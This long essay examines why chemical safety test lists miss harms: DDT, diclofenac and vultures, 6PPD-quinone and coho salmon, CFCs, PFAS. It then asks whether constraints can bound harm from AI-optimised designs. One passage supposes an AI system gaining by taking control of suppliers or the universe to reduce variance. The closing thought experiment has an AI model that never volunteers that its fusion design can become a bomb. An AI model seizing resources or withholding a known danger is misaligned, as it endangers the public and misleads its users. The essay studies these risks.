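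The worst damage involved DDE, which forms when DDT breaks down. This was a second surprise, because toxicologists generally believed that when an animal's body breaks down a poison, the products are less harmful. DDE lasts even longer than DDT and causes some birds to lay eggs with thin shells, which can crack during incubation even when the parents look healthy. Researchers discovered this by comparing recent eggs with eggs collected before 1945. In many species, the shells had thinned by 20 per cent or more. Feeding DDE to captive mallards, kestrels and ring doves also thinned their eggshells.

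Bald eagles, ospreys, peregrine falcons and brown pelicans disappeared from large parts of the United States. By 1972, when the US government cancelled the remaining uses of DDT on crops, Americans had used about 1,350 million pounds of it (about 610,000 tonnes). DDT was not the only cause of such losses elsewhere. *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* (Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci, 2026) attributes the first collapse of peregrines in several countries to related pesticides such as aldrin and dieldrin, which farmers used to coat seeds and which killed the birds outright.

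It is debatable how far anyone could have foreseen this. In August 1945 an Atlanta newspaper was already warning farmers that DDT could upset "the complex balance of nature", as Conis (2016) recounts in *DDT Disbelievers*, and federal scientists tested it on wild animals in Georgia soon afterwards. But people at the time mostly worried about bees, fish and birds near the spraying, not about thin eggshells in eagles many miles away. Chemists knew from the start that DDT was persistent, but they saw this as an advantage, because one treatment of a wall kept killing insects for months. The speech presenting the 1948 Nobel Prize for DDT also treated persistence as a merit, according to *DDT* by Bouwman, Bornman and colleagues.

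DDT is still useful for some purposes. South Africa stopped spraying it against malaria in 1996, and a mosquito that could survive the replacement insecticides returned. After serious outbreaks, the government resumed spraying DDT.

### A missing species: diclofenac

Diclofenac is an ordinary anti-inflammatory painkiller that people take and that vets in South Asia gave to cattle for pain and fever. DDT was so dangerous to birds of prey because it persists in the environment and builds up in fat. Diclofenac breaks down fairly quickly in the environment and is not strongly drawn to fat, so a regulator who had learned from DDT to screen new drugs for persistence and accumulation would probably have passed it.

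Farmers in the region left dead cattle in the open, where vultures ate them. A vulture can store about a fifth of its weight in food in its crop, a pouch above the stomach. About 1 kilogram of contaminated meat supplied a toxic dose of diclofenac, roughly 0.8 milligrams per kilogram of the bird's weight, according to modelling described in *Diclofenac toxicity in susceptible bird species*. Poisoned birds' kidneys failed, uric acid crystallised in their tissues, and they died within days.

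The three worst-affected species, all of the genus *Gyps*, once numbered tens of millions. Surveyors counted vultures along Indian roads in the early 1990s and repeated the count several times up to 2007. *The Population Decline of Gyps Vultures in India and Nepal Has Slowed* reports that by then white-backed vultures had fallen to 0.1 per cent of their earlier numbers, and the other two species together to 3.2 per cent.

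*Rate of Decline of the Oriental White-Backed Vulture Population in India* describes two kinds of evidence that diclofenac was the cause. Most of the dead wild vultures that researchers examined had both the crystals and traces of the drug. When researchers gave captive vultures doses that a scavenging bird might plausibly eat, those birds died in the same way. Adding a vulture to the safety tests would have helped only if it came from the right genus, because the North American turkey vulture tolerates diclofenac fairly well. India, Nepal and Pakistan banned veterinary use of the drug in 2006, and Bangladesh followed in 2010.

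The loss of the vultures also led to human deaths. Carcasses that vultures would have cleared in hours fed growing numbers of feral dogs, which spread rabies, and some rotted near water. *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (Frank and Sudarshan, 2024) compared death rates in Indian districts that had suited vultures with rates in districts that had not, before and after cheap diclofenac became available. It estimated that the loss of the vultures caused about 500,000 additional human deaths between 2000 and 2005. The estimate assumes that death rates in the two groups of districts would otherwise have moved together, which nobody can check directly. Even if it were five times too high, the drug's effect on vultures would have caused about 100,000 human deaths.

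### A missing breakdown product: 6PPD

Ground-level ozone cracks rubber. Since the 1960s, tyre manufacturers have added a chemical called 6PPD, which moves to the surface of the tyre and reacts with ozone before the rubber does. It makes up between 0.4 and 2 per cent of a tyre. This reaction also produces 6PPD-quinone, so any tyre in which the additive works as intended will produce some.

Tyres shed particles as they wear, and rain washes the particles and their chemicals into streams. In the 1990s, biologists in the US Pacific Northwest began systematically counting coho salmon in urban streams where people had restored the habitat. They found that adult fish returning from the sea were dying after storms, before they could spawn. In the worst-hit watersheds, autumn storms can kill more than 90 per cent of returning adults every year, according to *Roadway Runoff Induced Acute Mortality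 in Juvenile Coho Salmon*.

Researchers first linked the deaths to traffic and then to liquid that had been in contact with tyre rubber. That liquid contained more than two thousand chemicals. *Recent applications of mass spectrometry in the analysis of transformation products* describes how chemists separated them into smaller and smaller groups until they found the one that killed the fish, and published the result in December 2020. By then manufacturers had been using 6PPD for about half a century.

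The standard measure of a poison in water is the LC50, the concentration that kills half the test animals in a set time. For coho salmon, the first estimate was 0.79 micrograms of 6PPD-quinone per litre. Better methods and a pure commercial sample for comparison soon lowered the estimate to 0.095 micrograms, as *Acute Toxicity Testing of the Tire Rubber–Derived Chemical 6PPD‐quinone on Atlantic Salmon* explains. A quarter of a gram in an Olympic swimming pool would reach that concentration and kill half the coho in it within a day. *Uptake and Biotransformation of the Tire Rubber-derived Contaminants 6-PPD and 6-PPD Quinone* reports measured levels of up to 0.42 micrograms per litre in streams on the US West Coast and up to 2.3 in road runoff.

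A test of 6PPD alone could have missed all this, because 6PPD has a half-life of only about a day. Under a rule against persistent chemicals, that would count in its favour, even though it breaks down into the poison. Testing the quinone on standard laboratory fish might have missed it too, because zebrafish and fathead minnows are at least a hundred times less sensitive than coho. Even chum salmon, a close relative of coho, showed no symptoms when researchers exposed them to tyre particles.

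### What would a better list have needed?

These categories overlap. DDE was a breakdown product, diclofenac reached vultures through a food chain, and 6PPD-quinone went unnoticed partly because coho are unusually sensitive to it. To catch the harm from 6PPD in advance, a laboratory would have had to test 6PPD-quinone, the product 6PPD turns into, on coho.

The main obstacle to complete testing is the number of combinations of chemicals and species. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci put the number of registered chemicals at around 350,000 and the number of known fish species at more than 37,000, which makes about 13 billion pairs without counting birds, young animals, breakdown products or mixtures. In 1980 the director of an American federal laboratory described 1,587 short-term tests of 271 chemicals on 58 species of fish and invertebrates, which covered only about a tenth of the possible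 pairs. Laboratories therefore test a few convenient species, often one fish, one invertebrate and one plant, and extrapolate to other species.

A test list can also miss harm from mixtures. In one laboratory experiment, a combination of chemicals reduced reproduction in fish even though each was present at a level that would not have done so alone.

To allow for animals they have not tested, regulators usually take the lowest concentration that harmed a test animal, or the highest that did not, and divide it by a safety factor. This protects an untested species if it is only somewhat more sensitive than the test animal. A factor of ten would not have protected coho if the laboratory had relied on zebrafish.

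Any broad rule misses harms that do not depend on the property it covers. A rule about persistence, for example, would have caught both DDT and CFC-12 but missed diclofenac and 6PPD. Persistence also has little to do with thalidomide, which did its harm within weeks of a woman swallowing it.

### Harms that people already knew about

Leaded petrol differs from these cases because everyone involved knew that lead was poisonous. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, who later led the work on CFC-12, discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. Nearly twenty years earlier, doctors had described an epidemic of lead poisoning among children who swallowed house paint (Lanphear, Vorhees and Bellinger, *Protecting Children from Environmental Toxins*, 2005). In October 1924, five workers died after exposure to tetraethyl lead at a refinery in New Jersey. Sales paused while a government committee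 investigated, but they then resumed, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021.

Lead was already known to be toxic in 1921, so another toxicity test would only have confirmed it. The EEA places lead in petrol among a group of cases in which there was "more than sufficient evidence for much earlier action" and in which businesses were slow and sometimes obstructive. Better measurement could still have made some difference, because the dispute was about dose, not about whether lead poisoning belonged on a list of harms. The industry argued that exhaust spread the lead too thinly to matter, and it took decades of research to show that very small amounts impair children's intelligence.

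Manufacturers of PFAS, chemicals used in non-stick pans and waterproof coatings, withheld test results. *The Devil They Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) examines internal documents from two of the main manufacturers, DuPont and 3M. In 1961 DuPont's head of toxicology reported that materials used to make Teflon enlarged the livers of rats at low doses, and advised staff to handle them with extreme care. Later company studies found more signs of harm, but the companies kept most of these findings private for decades. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million to settle a complaint by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it had failed to report what it knew about one of these chemicals.

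The companies had run the tests, so a longer list of required tests would have produced more results for them to withhold. The public needed a rule that forced the companies to hand over their results and a regulator willing to act on them.

The distinction depends on who knew what and when, so a substance can change category. 6PPD-quinone was an unlisted harm until 2020 and has been a known harm since. As of May 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union had banned 6PPD, partly because tyres need some protection from ozone. Further deaths of coho salmon result from a choice about costs and alternatives. DDT had a similar history. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* made its harms famous in 1962, and a decade of argument followed before the United States banned it.

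### How safety lists grow

Regulators usually add a test after the harm it would have caught. Britain set up its Committee on the Safety of Drugs in June 1963, and the committee expected companies to follow new industry recommendations that included tests in pregnancy. Laboratories were to dose rabbits and either mice or rats from the first day of pregnancy to the day before birth, then count dead, reabsorbed and abnormal fetuses and stain the skeletons to reveal missing bones. The FDA had its own guidelines by 1966. Collins's *History and Evolution of Reproductive and Developmental Toxicology Guidelines* traces the need for such guidelines to thalidomide.

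The American guidelines concentrated on visible deformities, the kind of harm thalidomide had caused. They did not require anyone to check whether an animal that looked normal could also learn and behave normally. There was already reason to check, because children in Minamata, a Japanese fishing community, had developed cerebral palsy and intellectual disabilities after methylmercury contaminated the bay in the 1950s. Japan added behavioural tests to its requirements in 1974, and Britain in 1975. The EPA had guidelines for testing effects on the developing nervous system by 1991. Lanphear and colleagues warn that these tests may still miss changes in mood, impulsiveness and attention.

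Harm can also go undetected when a test exists but isn't used. By 2005 the EPA acknowledged that more than 140 registered pesticides were toxic to nerves, but it had received validated studies of effects on the developing nervous system for only nine.

The additions still help. Vargesson observes that drug testing now uses several species and that nothing like thalidomide has happened again, although some children in Brazil have been harmed because leprosy patients shared their thalidomide with others. A list built this way protects well against a repeat of an old disaster, but it protects against a new kind largely by accident, because its tests measure what went wrong before. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci doubt that regulators using even today's most advanced practices would reliably anticipate what happened to the vultures or the salmon.

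### How often do tests miss a serious harm?

Thalidomide, DDT, diclofenac and 6PPD are well known because they caused harm, so they are a biased sample. Many thousands of substances have been used for decades without causing any known harm on a large scale. If a hundred of the 350,000 registered chemicals had caused similar disasters, that would be only about one in 3,500. The successes of safety tests are also hard to see, because a company that finds a substance is poisonous in the laboratory usually drops it, and nobody writes about it. On this view, the case studies show that tests are imperfect, which was not in dispute, and give little reason to distrust a new substance that has passed them.

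Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci consider it "untenable" to conclude that most chemicals are harmless to wildlife. People notice dead vultures and salmon, but they do not monitor most species and have not named the majority. A snail or a beetle could vanish from a river system without anyone finding out. Luck also helped reveal the harms we know about, because somebody had kept old eggs, counted vultures before their numbers crashed, or remembered how rare a birth defect used to be.

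This is a good reason to think that the known cases are incomplete. It is much weaker evidence that there are many more, because if nobody monitors a river, we can't tell whether its snails are dying. It also applies less to the largest harms. Half a million human deaths are easier to notice than the loss of a beetle species, although economists did not connect those deaths in India with a cattle drug until the 2020s.

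Most of the 350,000 chemicals the critics cite never had a full set of safety tests, so they cannot count as successes for testing. Data on toxicity to aquatic life exist for only about 11 per cent of the chemicals registered in the European Union. If the rest have done no damage, that is because of their chemistry or the small quantities involved.

To estimate the rate of serious harm properly, researchers would have to take a random sample of substances that had all passed the same tests and follow them for decades through air, water, wildlife and people. The sample would have to be large, because even if they followed 300 substances and found no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A collection of disasters, however large, cannot replace such a study.

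Thalidomide and diclofenac show that passing a list of tests does not guarantee a limit on harm, since one counterexample is enough to defeat a guarantee. How often such cases occur matters for deciding how much to spend on looking for the next one. Companies introduce more than 2,000 new chemicals a year, so even if the tests missed a harm like these in only one of every 3,500, another such substance would appear about every two years.

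## When selecting designs makes unlisted harm more likely

A rate such as one disaster in every 3,500 chemicals applies to a chemical picked at random from those in use. Designers instead search for the candidate that performs best, which may be more or less likely than an ordinary candidate to cause an unlisted harm.

CFC-12 and thalidomide are enough to prove that safety lists have gaps. We therefore need separate evidence that optimisation, the search for the highest-scoring candidate, pushes designs into those gaps. If the search had no tendency to find them, the winning design would be no more dangerous than a random candidate that had passed the same tests.

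### Why optimisation produces extremes

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the second claim in general form in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that a system optimising an objective that depends on only k of n variables will "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

*Edge instantiation* illustrates this with a machine that maximises the number of smiling faces. It produces tiny faces every time, because smaller faces leave room for more of them. A loose definition of "smile" is only part of the problem, since a machine that picked at random among everything that met the definition would produce something odd only sometimes.

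Russell was right to say "often", because optimisation does not push every variable to an extreme. The size of each face reaches an extreme because size and number compete for the same material. Optimisation has no such effect on a variable unconnected to the objective, such as the colour of a refrigerator's door when the objective is cooling.

The kind of target matters too. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* compares ways for an AI system to make widgets, from a conventional factory that makes 10 to a takeover of the universe that makes 10⁶⁰. If the goal is as many widgets as possible, the takeover scores highest. If the goal is 15, an efficient factory is enough. But suppose the system loses (v − 15)² points whenever it makes v widgets instead of 15. Its average loss is then

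average loss = variance of v + (average of v − 15)²

In a well-run factory, the second term is zero, but breakdowns and late deliveries keep the first term above zero. The system can therefore still gain by building spare capacity and taking control of its suppliers.

Most items on a safety list are pass marks, which create less selection pressure than a goal to maximise. A molecule ten times less flammable than the limit gets no more credit than one that just meets it. But the selection pressure increases when the pass mark is so strict that only unusual molecules meet it.

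### A theorem about incomplete objectives

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when optimising an incomplete objective must lead to a bad outcome. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, s₁ to s_L, and true utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes must satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute sᵢ has a minimum value bᵢ. The person gives an AI system a proxy, a stand-in objective that covers only J of the attributes, with J < L. The system then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

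Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four may not add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because the other two are harder to measure. With starting values chosen here for illustration, the service develops like this:

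| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. True utility rises at first and then falls below its starting value, so early results would have encouraged the designers. The loss stops at 14.1 because setting the neglected attributes to zero uses the fewest resources in this example.

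Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the system settles at some final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so it would not have settled.

A low floor is harmless if the person barely minds it, so their main theorem needs two conditions. First, for any level of utility u, the feasible states at least as good as u must form a compact set (closed and bounded). Loosely, a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. Fully optimising any incomplete proxy then drives true utility below u. This holds for every u, however low, if the floor is low enough for that u.

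The proof starts from a state with the highest proxy score among all feasible states with utility of at least u. Such a state exists because the set is compact. Lowering an omitted attribute frees resources to spend on an attribute in the proxy. If the floor is low enough to allow this, the new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score than any feasible state with utility of at least u, so its own utility must be below u. The same is true of every feasible state with a proxy score that high, and a system that maximizes the proxy must end up in one of them.

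When the compactness condition holds, it is usually because of diminishing returns, meaning that the more of an attribute people already have, the less another unit of resources adds. Without diminishing returns, the result can fail. Suppose U = s₁ + s₂, the budget is s₁ + s₂ ≤ 10, and the proxy covers only s₁. The system could raise s₁ to 1,000 and lower s₂ to −990, and true utility would still be 10, because each unit taken from s₂ adds exactly one unit to s₁.

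Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to make the system hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. They concede that this is difficult, because designers would have to protect a large and unknown set of attributes. (Impact measures, which penalise change of any kind, are one attempt.)

The second remedy is to revise the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the system may waste resources, since it could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacted. If the system never wastes resources, people can update the proxy to include the J attributes where an extra unit of resources currently does the most good. True utility then rises, provided people check often enough to keep up with the system's changes to the world. With CFCs, more than forty years passed between the first sales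 and the first prediction of ozone loss, so even frequent reviews of the specification during that time would have found nothing to correct.

The theorem is about an incomplete objective, whereas a safety list is a set of constraints. The closest thing in the model to a listed constraint is a floor, the minimum value an attribute can take. Suppose a designer sets a high floor for every attribute except one that the proxy omits. The proof still works, because it doesn't change the other floors and requires only one omitted attribute that can fall far enough.

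Other parts of the model fit chemistry badly. In the model, damage to an omitted attribute always frees resources that raise the proxy, but thinning the ozone layer did not make refrigerators work better. The modelled system also pushes its proxy to the limit, while a chemist chooses from a finite set of molecules and stops. Real damage is also limited, since the amount of ozone is finite. The theorem therefore cannot show that choosing the best refrigerant raises the risk to the ozone layer. That depends on whether, among the molecules chemists can choose, those that perform better also tend to do more harm.

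### Picking the best of N candidates

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Let P be a candidate's performance and H its unlisted harm, each measured in standard deviations from the average candidate. Assume that the two follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve in two dimensions) with correlation ρ. Then

H = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of P. A designer measures P for N candidates and keeps the highest. The choice depends only on P, so the winner's Z still averages zero, and

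expected harm of the winner = ρ × expected maximum of P

| Candidates, N | Expected maximum of P | Expected harm, ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.16 | 0 | −1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.46 | 0 | −1.46 |

If performance and harm are uncorrelated, selection adds no harm, and if good performers tend to be less harmful, selection makes the chosen design safer. Even with ρ = 0.3, harm grows slowly with the number of candidates, N. Increasing N from a hundred to a million, about as many as Refgen generated, only doubles the harm.

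The chance of a rare, severe outcome grows faster than the average harm. Suppose a candidate causes a disaster if its harm is more than 3 standard deviations above the mean. A random candidate has about a 0.13 per cent chance of causing one. With ρ = 0.3, the best of a hundred candidates has about a 1 per cent chance, and the best of a million has about a 5 per cent chance, roughly forty times that of a random candidate.

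These figures depend on the joint normal distribution, under which zero correlation means that performance and harm are independent. Under other distributions, harm can depend on performance even when the correlation is zero. Suppose harm comes from unusual performance in either direction, so that H = P² − 1. The correlation between P and H is exactly zero, yet the best of a million candidates would on average have a harm about 16 standard deviations above the mean. A chemist who measured the correlation on a few hundred ordinary molecules would see no sign of this relationship.

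Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of strong selection depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal, meaning how often that discrepancy is very large. As the tail grows heavier, selecting on the measure first becomes useless for the goal and then becomes harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that in the harmful case, choosing a higher-scoring candidate lowers the expected value of what people wanted.

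Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the earlier assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. If both have light tails, dependence between them doesn't change the kind of effect. They also construct a case with a heavy-tailed discrepancy in which too much optimisation does harm.

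Chemical damage probably has a heavy tail, since most substances do little harm and CFCs did an enormous amount. So if the traits that make a product perform well also make it harmful, the table above is likely to understate the danger of the best performers. This overlap varies by product. Users valued DDT for its persistence, which also made it harmful, and 6PPD's protective reaction with ozone also produces the poison. Thalidomide's sedative effect has no obvious connection to its damage to embryos, so in that case the list may simply have omitted the harm.

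### How safety filters favoured long-lived gases

With CFCs, much of the pressure came from the safety constraints. McLinden and Huber (2020), in *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, add two requirements that Kettering did not list in his radio talk, that the new refrigerant be chemically stable and that it boil between 0 and −40°C. Stability was a sensible requirement, because a fluid that decomposes inside the machine is useless.

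Midgley's team began with the periodic table. They ruled out the metals, whose compounds don't evaporate easily, and the noble gases, which boil at too low a temperature. They also dropped elements whose compounds are mostly toxic or unstable. Eight elements remained: carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, sulphur, hydrogen, fluorine, chlorine and bromine. The chemists noticed that flammability and toxicity tended to decrease towards the top right of the table, and this led them to carbon compounds containing fluorine and chlorine.

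Replacing hydrogen with fluorine or chlorine generally makes such a molecule harder to burn and, as with CFC-12, harder for hydroxyl radicals to attack. Both processes are forms of oxidation, so a molecule that resists one tends to resist the other. Requiring low toxicity often favors inert molecules too, because many reactive molecules are poisonous. An inert molecule can therefore satisfy three seemingly different safeguards (stability, low flammability and low toxicity), but its inertness also makes it last a long time in the environment.

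The molecules that survive selection are unusual, because a random small molecule would probably not have lasted long enough in the air to reach the stratosphere in quantity. In *Limited options for low-global-warming-potential refrigerants*, McLinden, Brown and colleagues (2017) describe a screening of 56,203 small molecules built from Midgley's eight elements. They estimated each molecule's global warming potential (GWP), the warming that a kilogram of gas causes relative to a kilogram of carbon dioxide, usually over 100 years. GWP was below 200 for 52,565 of the molecules (94 per cent), mostly because they break down quickly in the air. GWP also depends partly on how strongly a gas absorbs infrared light, so it is an imperfect guide to persistence.

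McLinden and colleagues then searched a larger set of 184,000 molecules for one that would suit a small air conditioner. Only 138 had both a suitable critical temperature (the point above which a gas cannot condense) and a GWP below 1,000. Filtering for stability, toxicity and performance left 27. Those with good efficiency and low toxicity were all at least slightly flammable. One nonflammable candidate, R-1225ye(Z), gave about a quarter as much cooling per volume of gas as the standard refrigerant and had toxic effects in longer exposures. An engineer who insisted on a nonflammable fluid for such a machine would have had mostly long-lived gases to choose from.

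*Tradeoffs and Compatibilities of Chemical Properties in CpHqFrOs System* (Okamoto, 2019) found a similar pattern among 10,163 molecules of carbon, hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. More than 90 per cent met the climate limit, but only 3.7 per cent released little enough heat when burned. In a model trained on known gases, fluorine contributed more to global warming potential than any other chemical group, while groups richer in hydrogen contributed less.

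Suppose, in the normal model, that inertness and persistence had a correlation of just 0.3, and that a filter kept only the most inert 3.7 per cent of molecules. Average persistence among the remaining molecules would be about 0.66 standard deviations higher than before filtering, nearly as large a shift as picking the best performer out of a hundred. This shift would occur before anyone had compared the molecules' performance.

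Safety codes later strengthened this preference. In 1922 an advertisement could call propane the "odorless safety refrigerant" because the alternatives also burned and propane was not very poisonous. Once CFCs were available, nonflammability went from desirable to required for many uses. The 1939 edition of the main American standard placed many CFCs in its safest group, partly because of short tests on guinea pigs. McLinden and Huber explain that even under the 2019 edition, only refrigerants with lower toxicity and no flame propagation are practical in many buildings.

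The conflict persists in the refrigerants that came after CFCs. Low-GWP refrigerants are often much more flammable than the ones they replace, according to *Mapping the Flammability Space of Sustainable Refrigerant Mixtures*. Manufacturers have tried mixing them with nonflammable gases. By January 2020 there were 17 such blends of newer and older refrigerants that did not spread flame, and none had a GWP much below 540. The Kigali Amendment, a 2016 addition to the Montreal Protocol, requires the average GWP across all refrigerants to fall below about 265.

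### Constraints that reduce harms they do not name

Constraints can also select against an unlisted harm. When the Montreal Protocol forced carmakers to give up CFC-12, they switched to R-134a, a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC), which contains no chlorine. Negotiators were trying to save the ozone layer, but the new gas also had a GWP of about 1,300, against 10,200 for CFC-12. It contains hydrogen, so it breaks down sooner. McLinden and Huber cite one estimate that the treaty delayed climate change by 7 to 12 years. In terms of the best-of-N example, the ozone constraint was negatively correlated with warming, a harm it did not mention.

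The link between inertness and harm also has exceptions. Carbon dioxide is nonflammable and has low toxicity, and its GWP is only 1, so a kilogram that leaks from a refrigerator does very little damage, but it needs very high pressures. The hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), a newer family of refrigerants, have a double bond between carbon atoms that makes them break down quickly in the air, yet some are stable enough to use inside a machine. Several have low toxicity and burn only weakly. Chemists had made one of them, R-1234yf, by 1946, but the refrigeration industry had no reason to prefer it under the earlier lists and took an interest only after European rules limited the GWP of refrigerants in cars.

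A constraint against persistence can itself favour harmful traits, and 6PPD would have passed such a constraint. McLinden and Huber expect that future rules for refrigerants may also have to cover what the gases turn into in the atmosphere.

So safety constraints select for unlisted harm only when the same trait helps a design pass the tests and causes the harm. The danger grows when the trait helps a design pass several tests. A long list offers less protection than its length suggests if one trait is enough to satisfy most of it.

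AI search does not remove this pressure. When Goldszal and colleagues imposed suitable constraints, Refgen rediscovered HFCs and HFOs, the families that human chemists had already reached. Most of its output was PFAS, perhaps partly because the flammability limit favours fluorine, although a model's training data can also bias it towards fluorine. As the team generated more molecules, the number of new ones that met the constraints began to level off. Refrigerants have to be small molecules, and the number of those is limited, so a longer search eventually stops adding selection pressure. Drug designers search a far larger set of molecules, so a longer search can keep adding selection pressure well beyond that point.

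### Must every list have gaps?

All of this assumes that the list omits some harm. Young (2025) argues in *What is Harm?* that every such list must, because no specification can contain all the information about what is harmful.

The argument uses two quantities from information theory. Let O be the true answer to whether a given state of the world is harmful, and let I be the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) is the average uncertainty about the answer, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. (This H is a different quantity from the harm H above.) The mutual information I(O;I) is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's central theorem is

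I(O;I) < H(O)

so some uncertainty about harm always remains.

By a standard result, I(O;I) never exceeds H(O), and the two are equal exactly when the specification settles every case. The theorem's only substantive claim is therefore the strict inequality. Young's proof sketch starts from the premise that harm is external to the specification and so contains information the specification lacks. Perfect capture would contradict this, because the specification would then fully determine harm. But assuming that the specification lacks some information about harm already assumes that I(O;I) is smaller than H(O). Young therefore assumes the strict inequality and does not derive it from anything weaker.

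A fact that exists independently of a list can still be listed. Imagine an island with 16 species of plant, 8 of them poisonous. With a list of all eight poisonous species, people could tell which plants are safe to eat. Here H(O) and I(O;I) are both one bit. A list that named only four of the eight would carry about 0.31 bits, but that gap would come from careless botany, and another season of fieldwork could close it.

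Young later writes the relation as I(O;I) ≤ H(O) and presents it as testable. In this form it is true of any two variables, so no measurement could refute it. Young imagines 1,000 medical triage cases in which the entropy of harm is 0.8 bits and a system captures 0.4. Such a result would show that this system falls short, but not that every possible system must. Young acknowledges that the proof relies on assumptions that others could challenge, and that treating harm as yes-or-no leaves out its degree.

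The missing degrees of harm also weaken Young's proposed safety score, the ratio I(O;I)/H(O). Suppose 1,001 out of 10,000 substances are harmful, and a list flags 1,000 of them with no false alarms. The ratio would be about 99.7 per cent whether the missed substance destroyed the ozone layer or caused a mild rash.

Young is more persuasive about the ambiguity of the word "harm". Doctors who agree on every medical fact can still disagree about whether treating five moderately injured patients before one severely injured patient does more harm or less, and more testing would not settle the question. With CFCs, the gap was in people's knowledge of chemistry. Once they understood that the gas was thinning the ozone layer, few doubted that this was harmful.

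## Whether a list of constraints can bound harm from AI-generated designs

Young set out to prove that every safety list has gaps. The case against relying on a list needs much less, only that nobody can show the list to be complete. With B again as the ceiling on damage, the argument goes like this:

1. Passing a list guarantees damage of no more than B only if the list covers or blocks every pathway to damage greater than B.
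2. When people write a list for a novel artifact, they do not know all of those pathways.
3. Nobody can tell from the list which pathways it lacks.
4. So passing the list does not guarantee the ceiling.

### How well the premises hold

If a list is to keep harm below B, it must, almost by definition, cover or block every severe pathway. A list might do this by luck, and designs that passed it would then stay below B, but nobody could have promised this in advance. It is easier to promise a rate, for example that fewer than one in a hundred designs that pass will exceed B, but this requires a long record of designs that passed the same list. For AI-generated designs, the record must also come from the same kind of search, because selecting for performance can change how often designs carry an unlisted harm.

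The claim that people don't know all the severe pathways is too strong, because many new substances probably have no severe pathway that chemists have missed. The argument works just as well if people cannot rule one out, which is more worrying the more novel the artifact is. When Refgen rediscovers a hydrofluorocarbon, chemists can consult decades of measurements on closely related compounds. Goldszal and colleagues also report new classes of candidates, for which nobody has such a record.

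People can't tell what a list lacks from the list alone, but they have other ways to find out. They can compare the list with one for a similar product, which is how anyone would notice that Refgen's conditions omit ozone. They can also measure a total, as Rowland did for CFCs, or ask a chemist or a language model. These methods find some gaps but don't show that none remain.

Passing every listed constraint therefore doesn't, by itself, bound the harm a design could cause. The harm may still be small, and other evidence might bound it.

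### When a list does bound harm

A list can limit harms nobody has thought of if it restricts where an artifact goes, how much of it exists, or how long its effects last.

Suppose an AI system designs a solvent, and the only factory that uses it keeps it in a sealed steel vessel and burns the waste on site. The solvent might poison workers or wreck the vessel, but it will not accumulate in the Arctic. This limit on harm holds only while the vessel stays sealed and nobody uses the solvent elsewhere. CFC-12 was also first used in a closed system, as a refrigerant, but manufacturers later put it in spray cans. A specification therefore limits harm much less reliably if it only assumes containment than if somebody enforces it.

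Limiting quantity can also bound harm. The atmosphere holds roughly three billion tonnes of ozone. By Rowland's estimate, a tonne of CFC-11 destroys about 100,000 tonnes of it, or 0.003 per cent, over many decades, while sunlight makes more. A worldwide cap of one tonne would have protected the ozone layer even if no one had studied the ozone layer. But a cap on quantity is less reliable for a catalyst such as chlorine, because a small mass can do a lot of damage, and it fails for an organism that copies itself.

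If people can stop using an artifact and its effects then fade, the damage has a limit that depends on time:

total damage ≤ r × (time to notice + time to stop + time to clear)

Here r is the most damage the artifact can do in a year. For CFC-12, noticing took 44 years, stopping took another 22 in the main industrial countries, and the average molecule then lasts about a century. The time to notice is the hardest to bound, because it depends on somebody happening to look.

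Designs pose another problem because nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have copied it, whereas a government can close a factory.

### The fusion power generator

*The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, by AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, is a thought experiment about this problem. A user asks GPT-N, an imagined successor to today's GPT language models, to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that fits in a garage and can power a house. The design works as promised, the user puts the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power.

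The user never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered yes, but nothing prompted it to mention the risk. With so many people using the design, somebody eventually works out how to do it, and from then on anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

The generator satisfies the whole specification. Wentworth argues that people cannot follow all the consequences of a complicated system, so they don't know which questions to ask about it. Powerful AI would also be most useful for such systems. He compares an AI tool to a tablesaw, which is safe only if the operator uses it safely. That is usually acceptable for a saw, because anyone can see what the blade will do. Some saws now stop when the blade touches skin, and Wentworth wants AI to be more like those, so that designers deal with a danger once and users don't have to remember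 it every time.

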